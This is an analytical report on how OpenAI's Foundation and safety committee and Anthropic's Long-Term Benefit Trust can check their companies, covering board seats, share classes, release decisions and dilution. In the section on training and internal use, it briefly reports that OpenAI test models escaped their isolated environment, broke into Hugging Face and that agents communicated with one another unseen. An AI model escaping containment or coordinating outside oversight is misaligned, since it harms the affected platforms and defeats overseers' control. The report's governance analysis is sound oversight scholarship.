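The written consent of September 2024 defines the committee's authority, and the approval contract makes that authority binding on OpenAI Group. OpenAI has published neither document, though the memorandum quotes a short passage of the consent. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it is still in place.

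Without the missing texts, outsiders cannot tell how many committee members must agree to halt a release, or whether the Foundation's full board can overrule them. If it can, the committee's independence matters much less, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

It is also unclear how the committee's decisions would be enforced. The contract is between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and a board committee is not normally a legal person that can sue. If the company released a model against the committee's wishes, the Foundation would probably have to go to court or replace the company's directors. Unless the consent lets the committee act for the Foundation, the full board would make that decision, with the same overlap. The attorney general could still act on a breach of the memorandum, though probably only after the model was in use.

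### Training and internal use

A model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, agents had crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Restarting the tests was a safety decision, but it involved no release for the committee to halt.

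Whether the committee could have stopped the tests depends on which of its powers applies. It oversees both the development and the deployment of models, and its approval right appears to cover both, so on a broad reading OpenAI Group would have needed its approval to resume. The company could reply that the memorandum names halting a release as the strongest measure available, and that pausing training is different. That reply is rather weak, because pausing tests usually costs less than halting a product, and it would be odd if the committee could order only the more expensive measure. Still, the committee might have to win that argument before it could order a pause, and the tests would continue in the meantime.

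OpenAI's own rules do apply at this earlier stage. The Framework covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its systems can do. It also calls for protections against misbehavior by a model with High cyber capability before OpenAI uses that model internally on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. That rule became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

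OpenAI has also shown that it can slow down before a release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, described new safeguards that would guide the pace of its work, and Not For Private Gain noted that many training and testing jobs were still paused at that point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. But these are management's rules, and management can relax them. The committee would be a much stronger check if the unpublished contract clearly gave it approval rights at all three stages.

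### What the committee gets to know

Most of the committee's information comes from the company it oversees. Leaders brief it before major releases, and Kolter sees what OpenAI Group's board sees. If managers do not tell that board about a problem, he will not learn of it through his access to the board's information. The committee can demand further reports under the Framework, but it has to know enough about a problem to ask for them.

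The Hugging Face breach exposed a harder version of this problem, because even honest managers could not have briefed the committee on what they did not yet understand. In May, staff noticed that agents meant to work separately were communicating with each other, but they did not understand how serious this was. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether managers told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

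Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the research, models and employees that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee could ask, through the Foundation, for engineers to rerun a test or for direct access to an unreleased model. Doing this regularly would take staff, and the Foundation is not known to have any who work on oversight.

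In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. If these outside assessors reported directly to the committee, its members would have some evidence that had not passed through the managers whose decisions they review.

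## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board

The main power of Anthropic's Trust is to elect and remove most of the company's directors, and it has no committee that can halt a model. Its influence on safety therefore depends on whom it chooses and what those directors make the managers do.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a parent's trust for their children, who can sue if the trustee wastes the money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is instead a purpose trust, which Delaware allows to serve a stated goal without having beneficiaries. According to Morley and colleagues, who helped Anthropic draft it, its goal is to strike the same balance that Anthropic's directors must strike.

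A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it, so the trust agreement has to give someone else that right. Anthropic's agreement gives it to the company and to larger long-term stockholders, among others. Members of the public can't enforce the agreement, although the Trust exists for their long-term benefit.

Five voting trustees make the Trust's decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee, with only the powers needed to keep the Trust under Delaware law and courts.

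The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This reverse split did not change the Trust's power, because the voting right belongs to the class as a whole. The shares carried a very small financial claim in 2023, but the Class T share now has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Lichtenberg adds that it has no expiration date.

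The Trust's share pays nothing, so it gives the trustees no income to hire their own experts. They rely on an agreement that lets them request any information or resources from Anthropic that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, for example, or when the cost would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit to the Trust. The OpenAI Foundation is formally in a stronger position because its own board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. Morley and colleagues mention no such rule for the trustees.

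### How trustees join and leave

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. Each term lasts one year. Morley and colleagues presented the short terms as a form of accountability, because the trustees must regularly judge one another's work. But the same small group also holds the elections, so annual terms make it as easy to drop a trustee who keeps raising objections as one who does nothing.

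Trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, before appointing a new trustee. The chief executive therefore has a say, but no veto, in choosing the people who pick most of the board that supervises him. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

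The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July. This also means that trustees lose no money if they never challenge the company.

For three years outsiders could not read the rules behind these arrangements. On 7 October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust agreement was still secret. Anthropic published it less than three weeks later as one of 33 exhibits to its stock-market filing, which are catalogued in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). On this point Anthropic is now more open than OpenAI, which has not published the contract that gives its safety committee authority over the company.

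### From one director to a majority

Under the original plan, the Trust would go in steps from choosing one of Anthropic's five directors to choosing three, giving it a majority by 2027 at the latest. Investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds received their own new board seat when the Trust began.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the gradual start. It wanted time to correct an experimental design, and it believed that a company works best with simple governance when it is young but needs stronger checks as it matures and affects society more. The drawback was that directors chosen by the founders and investors could outvote the Trust's directors for almost three years, as Anthropic became one of the leading AI developers.

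The board later grew to seven seats, four of which the Trust fills. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The others were Jay Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention who had chosen him, but loops inferred by elimination that it was the Trust.

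The other three directors at the time were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had chosen. Anthropic's listing, which closed on 20 November 2026, changed how stockholders fill those three seats.

| Seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust | The Trust, with extra approval needed for one seat |
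| Two | Common stockholders | A general stockholder vote, in which the founders' share has 50.1 percent |
| One | Preferred stockholders, meaning the earlier investors | The same general vote |

The investors therefore lost their separate seat, while the Trust kept its four. The Trust's directors must hold a majority of all authorized seats, not just the filled ones. If Anthropic enlarged its board to nine, the Trust would need five seats. The company cannot dilute the Trust's majority by adding directors, although it can dilute an ordinary stockholder by issuing shares.

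Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reported that the proposed charter attached additional approval requirements to one of the Trust's seats, but did not name the approver. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors. If someone outside the Trust can reject its candidate for that seat, the trustees can freely choose only three, which is less than a majority.

loops raised another possible limit on the trustees' choice. Before the listing, the Trust was apparently a party to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published, and such an agreement could have required it to appoint certain kinds of directors. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company lists its stock, and Rijo's list of the exhibits does not include one. It does include a separate stockholders' agreement.

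Because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements, including having an independent committee nominate directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The committee cannot take the Trust's seats away, but the Trust, which was meant to make the board more independent, has made it easier for a senior manager to help choose the other directors.

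### The chief executive's casting vote

Kreps resigned in May 2026, about a month after Narasimhan's appointment, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left six directors, three chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

Suppose the Trust's three directors wanted to delay a model's release for another month of testing, and the two Amodeis and Razavi wanted to release it. If a fourth Trust director agreed to wait, the Trust's directors would win four to three. With that seat empty, the vote would tie at three to three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board is supposed to oversee, would decide.

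Amodei presumably could not break a tie in a vote to dismiss him, because he would have a conflict of interest, but a tied motion would fail anyway. The Trust's directors would therefore need one more colleague's vote. If Amodei stayed out of the meeting, their three votes out of five would be enough.

The trustees can solve this problem themselves by filling the seat, as loops urged. This would be harder if the empty seat is the one that requires extra approval.

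It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the listing. Before the offering, loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the closing, and the company's October filing included a proposed new charter. Sharma's summary of that charter covers the Trust's majority and the extra approval but does not mention a tie-break, and neither do the articles by Lichtenberg, Reuters and Stokel-Walker on the new structure. This is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the rule, because journalists could easily have left out something so technical. If the rule remains, it matters whenever an even number of directors vote, which can happen even with seven directors if one is ill or has a conflict of interest.

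### Notice, advice and a narrow veto

The Class T share also entitles the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Anthropic called these terms "protective provisions", a name investors normally use for a right to block something, but they require only notice. According to loops, the actions that required notice under the charter before the listing included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a transfer of most of the company's shares.

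OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for a merger or a sale of material assets. Anthropic would only have to notify the trustees before handing a powerful model to a business partner. The trustees could object, ask the directors they had chosen to vote against the transfer, and replace those directors if they refused. The value of the right to notice depends heavily on the length of the notice, because the trustees need time to use their power over the board.

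The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, who don't have to follow the advice. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became a trustee, Anthropic said this advice covers how to maximize the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. The trustees can also state their views publicly, as in the commentary that ends Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

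Anthropic's filing does not show that the Trust has a general veto. According to Anthropic, the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. As the newsletter Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic also said explicitly that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published the filing, a *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) had described the Trust as able to block important decisions.

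The Trust does have a direct say over models in one situation under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in a Risk Report. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model would add relatively little danger because other companies' AI systems already pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, according to Sharma.

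For example, Anthropic's tests might show that a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks, and that its safeguards would stop only some of them. If a rival were already selling an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's managers could argue that criminals would use the rival's. That may be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument. Anthropic's policy requires its managers to convince people who have no financial interest in the release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, but leaves the decision to management unless the safety committee steps in.

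Still, this power is narrow. If the managers conclude that their safeguards are good enough in themselves, they do not need the Trust's approval, even if the trustees have doubts. The managers also write the report, so they have some control over which argument it relies on. And the approval rule is in a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter. Sharma thought investors should ask who makes sure the company gets the approvals before it proceeds.

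### From the trustees to a release decision

In all other cases, the Trust influences releases indirectly. The trustees choose most of the directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and his staff decide what to release.

Anthropic makes release decisions separately for each model. Before each release, its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the model, restrict who can use it or keep it from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessments and resulting plans are adequate.

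A safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps oversee this work. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust. The committee's name is similar to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but neither Sharma nor Reuters described it as having the power to halt a release on its own. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board. The board could still take up the question and order management to wait, as in any Delaware company.

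Suppose the trustees believe that a model needs two more months of testing, while the chief executive plans to release it next week on the grounds that its safeguards are adequate. The Trust's approval is not required. To stop the release, the trustees might have to go through all of these steps:

1. They learn about the danger from the company, or know enough to request the test results.
2. They advise the chief executive and the directors to wait.
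3. If the chief executive refuses, they try to persuade a majority of the board to order a delay.
4. If the board refuses, they remove some of the directors they chose and appoint others, who then have to study the question and vote.
5. If the chief executive defies the new board, it dismisses him.

The release could go ahead before the board orders a delay. The third step is also difficult, even though the Trust chooses most of the board. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so the trustees cannot simply tell them how to vote. If the three directors elected by stockholders oppose a delay, it passes only if all four of the Trust's directors support it. Those four may also weigh the revenue that Anthropic would lose, because they have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests even on safety questions. Anthropic has not described any rule like OpenAI's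 mission-only clause.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would also have to learn of the danger, but it could then require the delay itself. The Foundation would have to replace directors only if managers ignored the committee.

The difference in speed matters most in the last days before a release. Over a longer period the trustees can do much more, because the board they elect also chooses the chief executive and can set the budget for safety research. A director who insists on more testing staff months before a release may prevent a last-minute dispute that the trustees would be too slow to win.

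## Who can check, amend or end the Trust's powers

The trustees can influence Anthropic only while the Trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. From the beginning, stockholders could take that right away if enough of them agreed, and in 2024 a critic asked whether this left the Trust with any real power. The stock-market listing then gave the founders and employees votes that also limit the Trust.

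### The stockholders' override

Anthropic wanted a Trust that investors could not easily undo, but it also expected its first design to need changes. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, described balancing these aims as one of the company's hardest design problems. Its lawyers, Morley and colleagues, set out three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust could elect most of the board, because after that the Trust would in effect control both sides of the agreement. Or a supermajority of stockholders could make the change alone, even if every trustee objected.

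The lawyers called the supermajority a failsafe against the trustees' actions. Investors had good reason to want one, because five people with no money in the company would choose most of its board and their own successors. The trust agreement lets Anthropic and some large stockholders go to court if the trustees break its rules, but that doesn't help if they follow the rules and make bad decisions. Anthropic planned to raise the required supermajority as the Trust chose more directors, since the company would know more about how the design worked and the stakes would be higher.

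The announcement did not give the size of the supermajority. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that nobody could judge the Trust without that number. It warned that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the threshold easily. Even without a vote, trustees who knew that stockholders could abolish the Trust might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked. The website accepted that another group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or abused its position.

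AI Lab Watch also took the secrecy as evidence that the terms were weak, since publishing a percentage would have almost no downside for Anthropic. The suspicion was fair, but the secrecy was not strong evidence, because private companies rarely publish agreements with their investors. Part of the worry turned out to be misplaced. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and would not count toward any supermajority.

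### What the charter revealed

Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware company's charter from the state, and AI Lab Watch did so later in 2024. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that stockholders could meet the threshold for changing the Class T provisions in either of two ways:

- **By group.** A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock (held by early investors) and a majority of most other voting preferred stock all had to agree.
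- **By total votes.** Holders of 75 percent of the voting power had to agree, not counting Class T or nonvoting preferred stock. In November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority, this rose to 85 percent.

The group route needed only simple majorities, although Anthropic had spoken of "sufficiently large supermajorities", but it could not succeed without the founders. The other route could succeed without them unless they held more than a quarter of the votes that counted, or more than 15 percent after the increase.

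Stockholders also needed the approval of at least 75 percent of the directors to change these parts of the charter. This protected the Trust much more as it gained seats. When the Trust chose one director of five, the other four could approve a change alone. When it chose three of five, at least two of its own directors had to agree. On the present board of seven, 75 percent means six directors, so the same rule would require the agreement of three of the Trust's four. Trustees who expected such a vote could also replace directors who planned to support it.

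The critic wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that his concerns "all still stand in some form" and that finding nothing bad in the charter was only a small improvement. After studying the share classes more closely, he tentatively called the thresholds reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. By the end of 2024, "powerless" was too strong a word, at least judging by the charter. But the trust agreement had its own amendment rules, and stockholders who could rewrite that agreement would not need to change the charter.

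loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter in force in October 2026. It contained no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. It did allow Class T to become ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. If an override still existed, loops reasoned, it had to be in the trust agreement.

### The founders' share

At the listing in November 2026, Anthropic issued its single Class F share to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no part in the vote.

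The share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to decide who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control. As Popular AI pointed out, the founders and the Trust together elect the entire board, but their powers should not be added together like percentages of one vote.

Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four founders control the share. They can fill all three seats even if the other three founders and every public stockholder vote against them. If no majority forms, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes, so public stockholders decide rather than the Trust. For example, if two founders abstain and the other five split three to two over a board candidate, neither side has a majority. If 60 percent of Class A votes favor the candidate, 60 percent of the share's votes do too, and the candidate wins.

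Anthropic created the Trust so that directors would answer to people with no financial interest in the company. The seven founders may well be "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Anthropic believes, but they still own a great deal of its stock, and two of them run the company. Their share gives managers a permanent say in who sits on the board that oversees them.

The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Public stockholders would then elect the three directors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until then, and the Trust to run it afterward because its four directors would no longer face a united group of founders.

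### A seat that employees may decide

The listing also created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic describes it on the cover of its prospectus as having no economic rights and a vote "only on certain limited matters". One of those matters is probably the Trust seat that needs extra approval.

Most likely, the Trust picks a director for this designated seat, and the nominating committee of Anthropic's board decides whether to approve the choice. If the committee rejects the choice, the employees would vote. They would also vote if the Trust wanted to remove the designated director without cause, since otherwise the Trust could accept an approved director and dismiss that person the next day. This is an inference, because the prospectus cover confirms that employees have a limited vote but does not describe how it works. This arrangement would explain why Mowshowitz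 concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

If the trustees chose a researcher who has publicly argued for slower releases, the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, could withhold its approval. The trustees could then campaign for their candidate among the staff or look for someone else. If the seat stayed empty in the meantime, the Trust and the founders would each have three directors, so the committee would gain something from the delay even if it expected to lose the employee vote.

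Employees might not side with the founders. Many work on safety or joined the company because of its mission, and they know more about its models than most outside directors could. If they backed the researcher, the founders would have lost. But employees of AI companies usually own stock, which could fall in value when the company holds back a profitable model. They also work for the managers whom the designated director would help oversee. If the ballot were not secret, some would hesitate to vote against their chief executive's wishes.

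### Who must agree to end Class T now

Delaware law limits the power to override the Trust. A company's board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. If the amendment would weaken the powers of one class of stock, the holders of that class also get a separate vote. The Trust is the only holder of Class T, so it can veto any amendment that would weaken its share. The founders can do the same for Class F.

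| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Weaken or abolish Class T in the charter | A majority of the board, holders of a majority of the general votes (normally the founders) and the Trust |
| Weaken or abolish Class F in the charter | A majority of the board and the founders |
| Amend the trust agreement with the trustees' consent | The trustees and the stockholders |
| Amend the trust agreement without the trustees' consent | A supermajority of stockholders |

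The charter rows give the minimum under Delaware law. A charter can require more, as Anthropic's did in 2024. The last two rows follow the design that Morley and colleagues described in 2023.

A merger could get around the class vote, because under Delaware law that vote does not cover mergers unless the charter says so. But the board would have to approve the merger, and the Trust elects most of the board. The directors would also not have to take the highest offer, as the *Drakes Landing* case showed. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasted this with Twitter, an ordinary corporation whose directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him unsuitable.

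The main danger to the Trust is still the supermajority provision in the trust agreement. Its threshold after the listing may differ from the earlier 85 percent. If the count includes the founders' share, other stockholders can reach at most 49.9 percent without them. If the founders joined them, an 85 percent threshold would require another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes.

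The founders' Class A shares would provide some of those votes. Lichtenberg put their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven combined. Their share of the vote is larger because business partners' Class N shares carry almost no votes. Unlike in 2024, outside investors cannot abolish the Trust on their own, but they could help the founders do it.

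Outsiders can now read the trust agreement, but not the earlier voting agreement. AI Lab Watch also wanted Anthropic to promise to announce any change to the Trust's powers. Anthropic's listing partly meets this request, because public companies must report charter amendments to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That rule does not cover a change to the trust agreement alone, although Anthropic would probably have to disclose a change that shifted control of its board.

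### If the Trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Suppose the Trust has filled all four of its board seats, and those four directors agree to replace the chief executive because he keeps releasing models before safety staff finish testing them. The other three directors and all seven founders object.

Four of the seven directors can hold a meeting even if the other three stay away, and under Delaware's ordinary rules four votes are enough to win. If they dismissed the chief executive, he would keep his seat on the board, because the founders' share elects him to it. His successor would report to a board that includes him and his sister, who chairs it.

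The founders' 50.1 percent gives them no direct way to reverse the dismissal. They cannot remove the Trust's directors without cause, and disagreeing over a dismissal is not cause. Adding seats would not help, because the Trust must always elect a majority. They cannot amend the charter without the board's approval. If they sued, a court would probably uphold the dismissal as long as the four directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

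The founders might be able to respond through the bylaws, which set the rules for board meetings. Delaware law lets stockholders change bylaws without the board's consent, and it lets bylaws require more than a simple majority of directors for some decisions. If the founders had foreseen the dismissal, they could have tried to use their 50.1 percent to require five votes out of seven, which would have saved the chief executive. If they changed the rule afterward, it could stop the four directors from appointing a permanent successor. Anthropic's charter might rule out such a bylaw or require a larger vote to adopt it, and the Trust would certainly argue in court that it defeated the purpose of Class T.

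Changing one director's mind would be simpler. If one of the Trust's four directors switched sides, the founders' three would have the fourth vote they need to reinstate the chief executive. The trustees could then replace that director. But Lichtenberg counted only four sitting trustees in October, with one seat empty, so they might split evenly on this. If they agreed, their new director could restore the majority and the dismissal would stand.

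That changes if the director who switched holds the designated seat. If the employee vote works as described above, the trustees would need the employees' agreement to remove that director without cause. The staff would then, in effect, decide who runs Anthropic. They would be voting while colleagues were threatening to resign and the share price was probably falling.

The founders' last formal option is to override the Trust. They would have to persuade enough Class A holders to reach the supermajority, and because the company is now public, the campaign would probably take weeks. Large investment funds might join them if they thought the dismissal had damaged the company. If the founders succeeded, they could rewrite the trust agreement to replace the trustees. The new trustees could then choose directors who would reinstate the chief executive.

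If the four directors stay united and the override fails, the chief executive stays out. The founders could still leave and take many staff with them. But if leaving Anthropic also means leaving Founder LLC, the departure of five of the seven would end their special share after 90 days. The Trust would have won the legal contest but might control a much weaker company.

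## Voting control as the economic stake shrinks

The Foundation and the Trust keep their votes for directors no matter how many shares their companies sell to others. The Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which shrinks with each funding round, while the Trust owns no stake in Anthropic. This difference matters for safety because an owner who shares in the profits also shares in the cost of a delay.

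### The Foundation's stake since October 2025

The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization, which valued OpenAI Group at $500 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which the *Times* obtained. According to that report, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group on 31 December 2025, plus rights to about $26.8 billion of further shares. It had started the year with about $14 million. It is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

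In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI, valuing it at $730 billion before the investment. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion but gave no percentage. More investors joined, and by early April the round had reached $122 billion and the valuation $852 billion, according to Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft's 17x Gain, SoftBank's Big Position*. In September Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

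OpenAI does not appear to have published the Foundation's percentage after this round. If the company issued no other shares in the meantime, the stake fell from 26 percent to about 22 percent. The true figure is probably a little lower, because technology companies regularly issue stock to employees.

The leaked table, a reconstructed spreadsheet that the investor Sheel Mohnot posted on X, doesn't settle the matter. It lists Microsoft at 26.79 percent, almost exactly its stake before the round. Unless Microsoft bought more shares, that stake should have dropped to about 23 percent. Whoever built the spreadsheet seems to have multiplied the old percentage by the new valuation.

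### How dilution works

When a company sells new shares, its existing owners keep the shares they had, but those shares are now a smaller fraction of the total. Let s₀ be an owner's starting stake, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the fraction of the enlarged company that new investors receive in each round. If the owner buys nothing, its stake after n rounds is:

sₙ = s₀ × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

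Suppose OpenAI sells 5 percent of itself in one round, 10 percent in the next and 8 percent in a third. The Foundation's stake falls from 26 percent to 24.7, then 22.2, then about 20.5 percent. The Foundation still elects every director through its Class N shares, and OpenAI Group cannot create another class with votes on directors unless the Foundation agrees.

Dilution does not necessarily make an owner poorer. In the 2026 round, new investors paid $122 billion for 14.3 percent of OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion before the investment and $852 billion after it. The Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent, but it was still worth about $190 billion. The Foundation would have lost money only if OpenAI had sold the new shares for less than they were worth.

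The Foundation did lose some influence over the two-thirds vote by which other shareholders can remove an OpenAI director. At 26 percent, it could oppose a removal and force them to win about 90 percent of the remaining shares. At 20.5 percent, they would need about 84 percent, and if the Foundation had sold all its ordinary stock, only 67 percent. A smaller stake therefore leaves the Foundation in control but exposes its directors to more disruption.

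The stake also lets the Foundation sue over the directors' balancing duty, because it is far above the minimum holding for such a lawsuit. The Trust's single share has no economic value and would not meet that minimum, so the Trust would have to rely on replacing directors unless larger stockholders joined it in a lawsuit.

### A warrant that pays only for enormous growth

The $26.8 billion of share rights is presumably the Foundation's warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A warrant can be worth a lot today even though it may never pay out, because buyers would pay for the chance that it will.

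The condition is based on the share price, so it is harder to meet than a tenfold rise in the company's valuation if OpenAI issues more shares. OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040 if it issued no new shares, and more than $10 trillion if it doubled the number of shares. By the February round, the share price had risen by roughly half at most.

OpenAI says the Foundation's warrant will bring it more equity the further the share price rises above a set level. Suppose that level is $1,000, ten times a 2025 price of $100. If shares trade at $1,500 in 2040, the right to buy one for $1,000 is worth $500, or a third of a share. At $3,000, it is worth two-thirds of a share. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it might add one percentage point to the Foundation's stake or ten.

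The warrant can also make riskier strategies more attractive to the Foundation. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly leave the share price at eight times its 2025 level, while a reckless one would have an even chance of raising it to sixteen times that level or reducing it to zero. Ordinary shares are worth the same on average under both strategies, but the warrant pays only if the reckless one succeeds, and then it pays a large amount. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 about a general preference for growth. The warrant creates a more specific problem because it pays only in an extreme success, whereas the Foundation's ordinary shares also reward steady growth.

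It is hard to know how much the warrant affects anyone's thinking. The payment is 14 years away, and most current directors will probably have left by then. The mission-only clause also forbids directors to consider the warrant in safety decisions.

### What a delay costs each owner

If holding back a model for six months cut OpenAI's value by $20 billion, an owner with 26 percent would lose $5.2 billion, and one with 20.5 percent would lose $4.1 billion. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by the same amount, the Trust would lose nothing.

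The $5.2 billion would come from the Foundation's charitable funds, so a director who voted for the delay would lose no money unless he or she also owned OpenAI stock. Directors would face a different pressure from a founder with a fortune in the company, but it could be harder to resist, because a director can give in to it for an honorable reason. Five billion dollars would pay for a great deal of medical research, and the patients who would benefit are as much a part of humanity as the people a dangerous model might hurt.

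A stake can also give an owner a reason to be cautious. If a released model caused an accident that cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a 26 percent owner would lose $26 billion, so even an owner who cared only about money would want to prevent it. If the six-month delay lowered the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points, it would save the company $10 billion on average and cost it $20 billion. The owner's share of the $10 billion net loss would be $2.6 billion.

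An owner who cared only about money would refuse this delay whatever the size of its stake, because the stake multiplies the costs and savings equally. The size matters once the owner also cares about people outside the company. Suppose the Foundation's directors would give up $1 billion to spare the public the damage from such an accident. They would refuse the delay with a 26 percent stake, because it would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion, but accept it with a 5 percent stake, because it would cost $500 million.

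The example assumes that directors decide by adding up dollars, which the mission-only clause is meant to prevent. But it explains why the Foundation might protect safety better as its stake shrinks, provided that it keeps its votes.

### The ordinary case against controllers with small stakes

Corporate lawyers usually see full control with a small stake as a danger. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, legal scholars who study companies with several classes of stock, have warned about "small-minority controllers", who have enough votes to run a company but own little of it. Such a controller keeps all of any private benefit from a decision but bears only a fraction of the damage to the company.

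For example, a controller might be able to make the company buy a relative's business, a deal worth $50 million to the controller personally. The controller gains from the deal if their share of the company's loss is less than $50 million.

| Controller's stake | Company loss below which the deal still pays the controller |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million |
| 26% | $192 million |
| 5% | $1 billion |
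| 1% | $5 billion |
| None | No limit |

The loss that the controller would tolerate grows faster as the stake shrinks. Going from 50 percent to 26 percent adds $92 million to that loss, while going from 5 percent to 1 percent adds $4 billion.

The same arithmetic applies to a mission-holder. If it wants to protect the public from a dangerous model, a small stake makes it willing to let the company lose a great deal of money to do so. This indifference to the share price is a fault in an ordinary controller, because other investors pay for the controller's private advantage, but it is the reason for having a mission-holder. Investors still pay, while the public gets the benefit. Both companies disclosed the arrangement to the people buying their stock.

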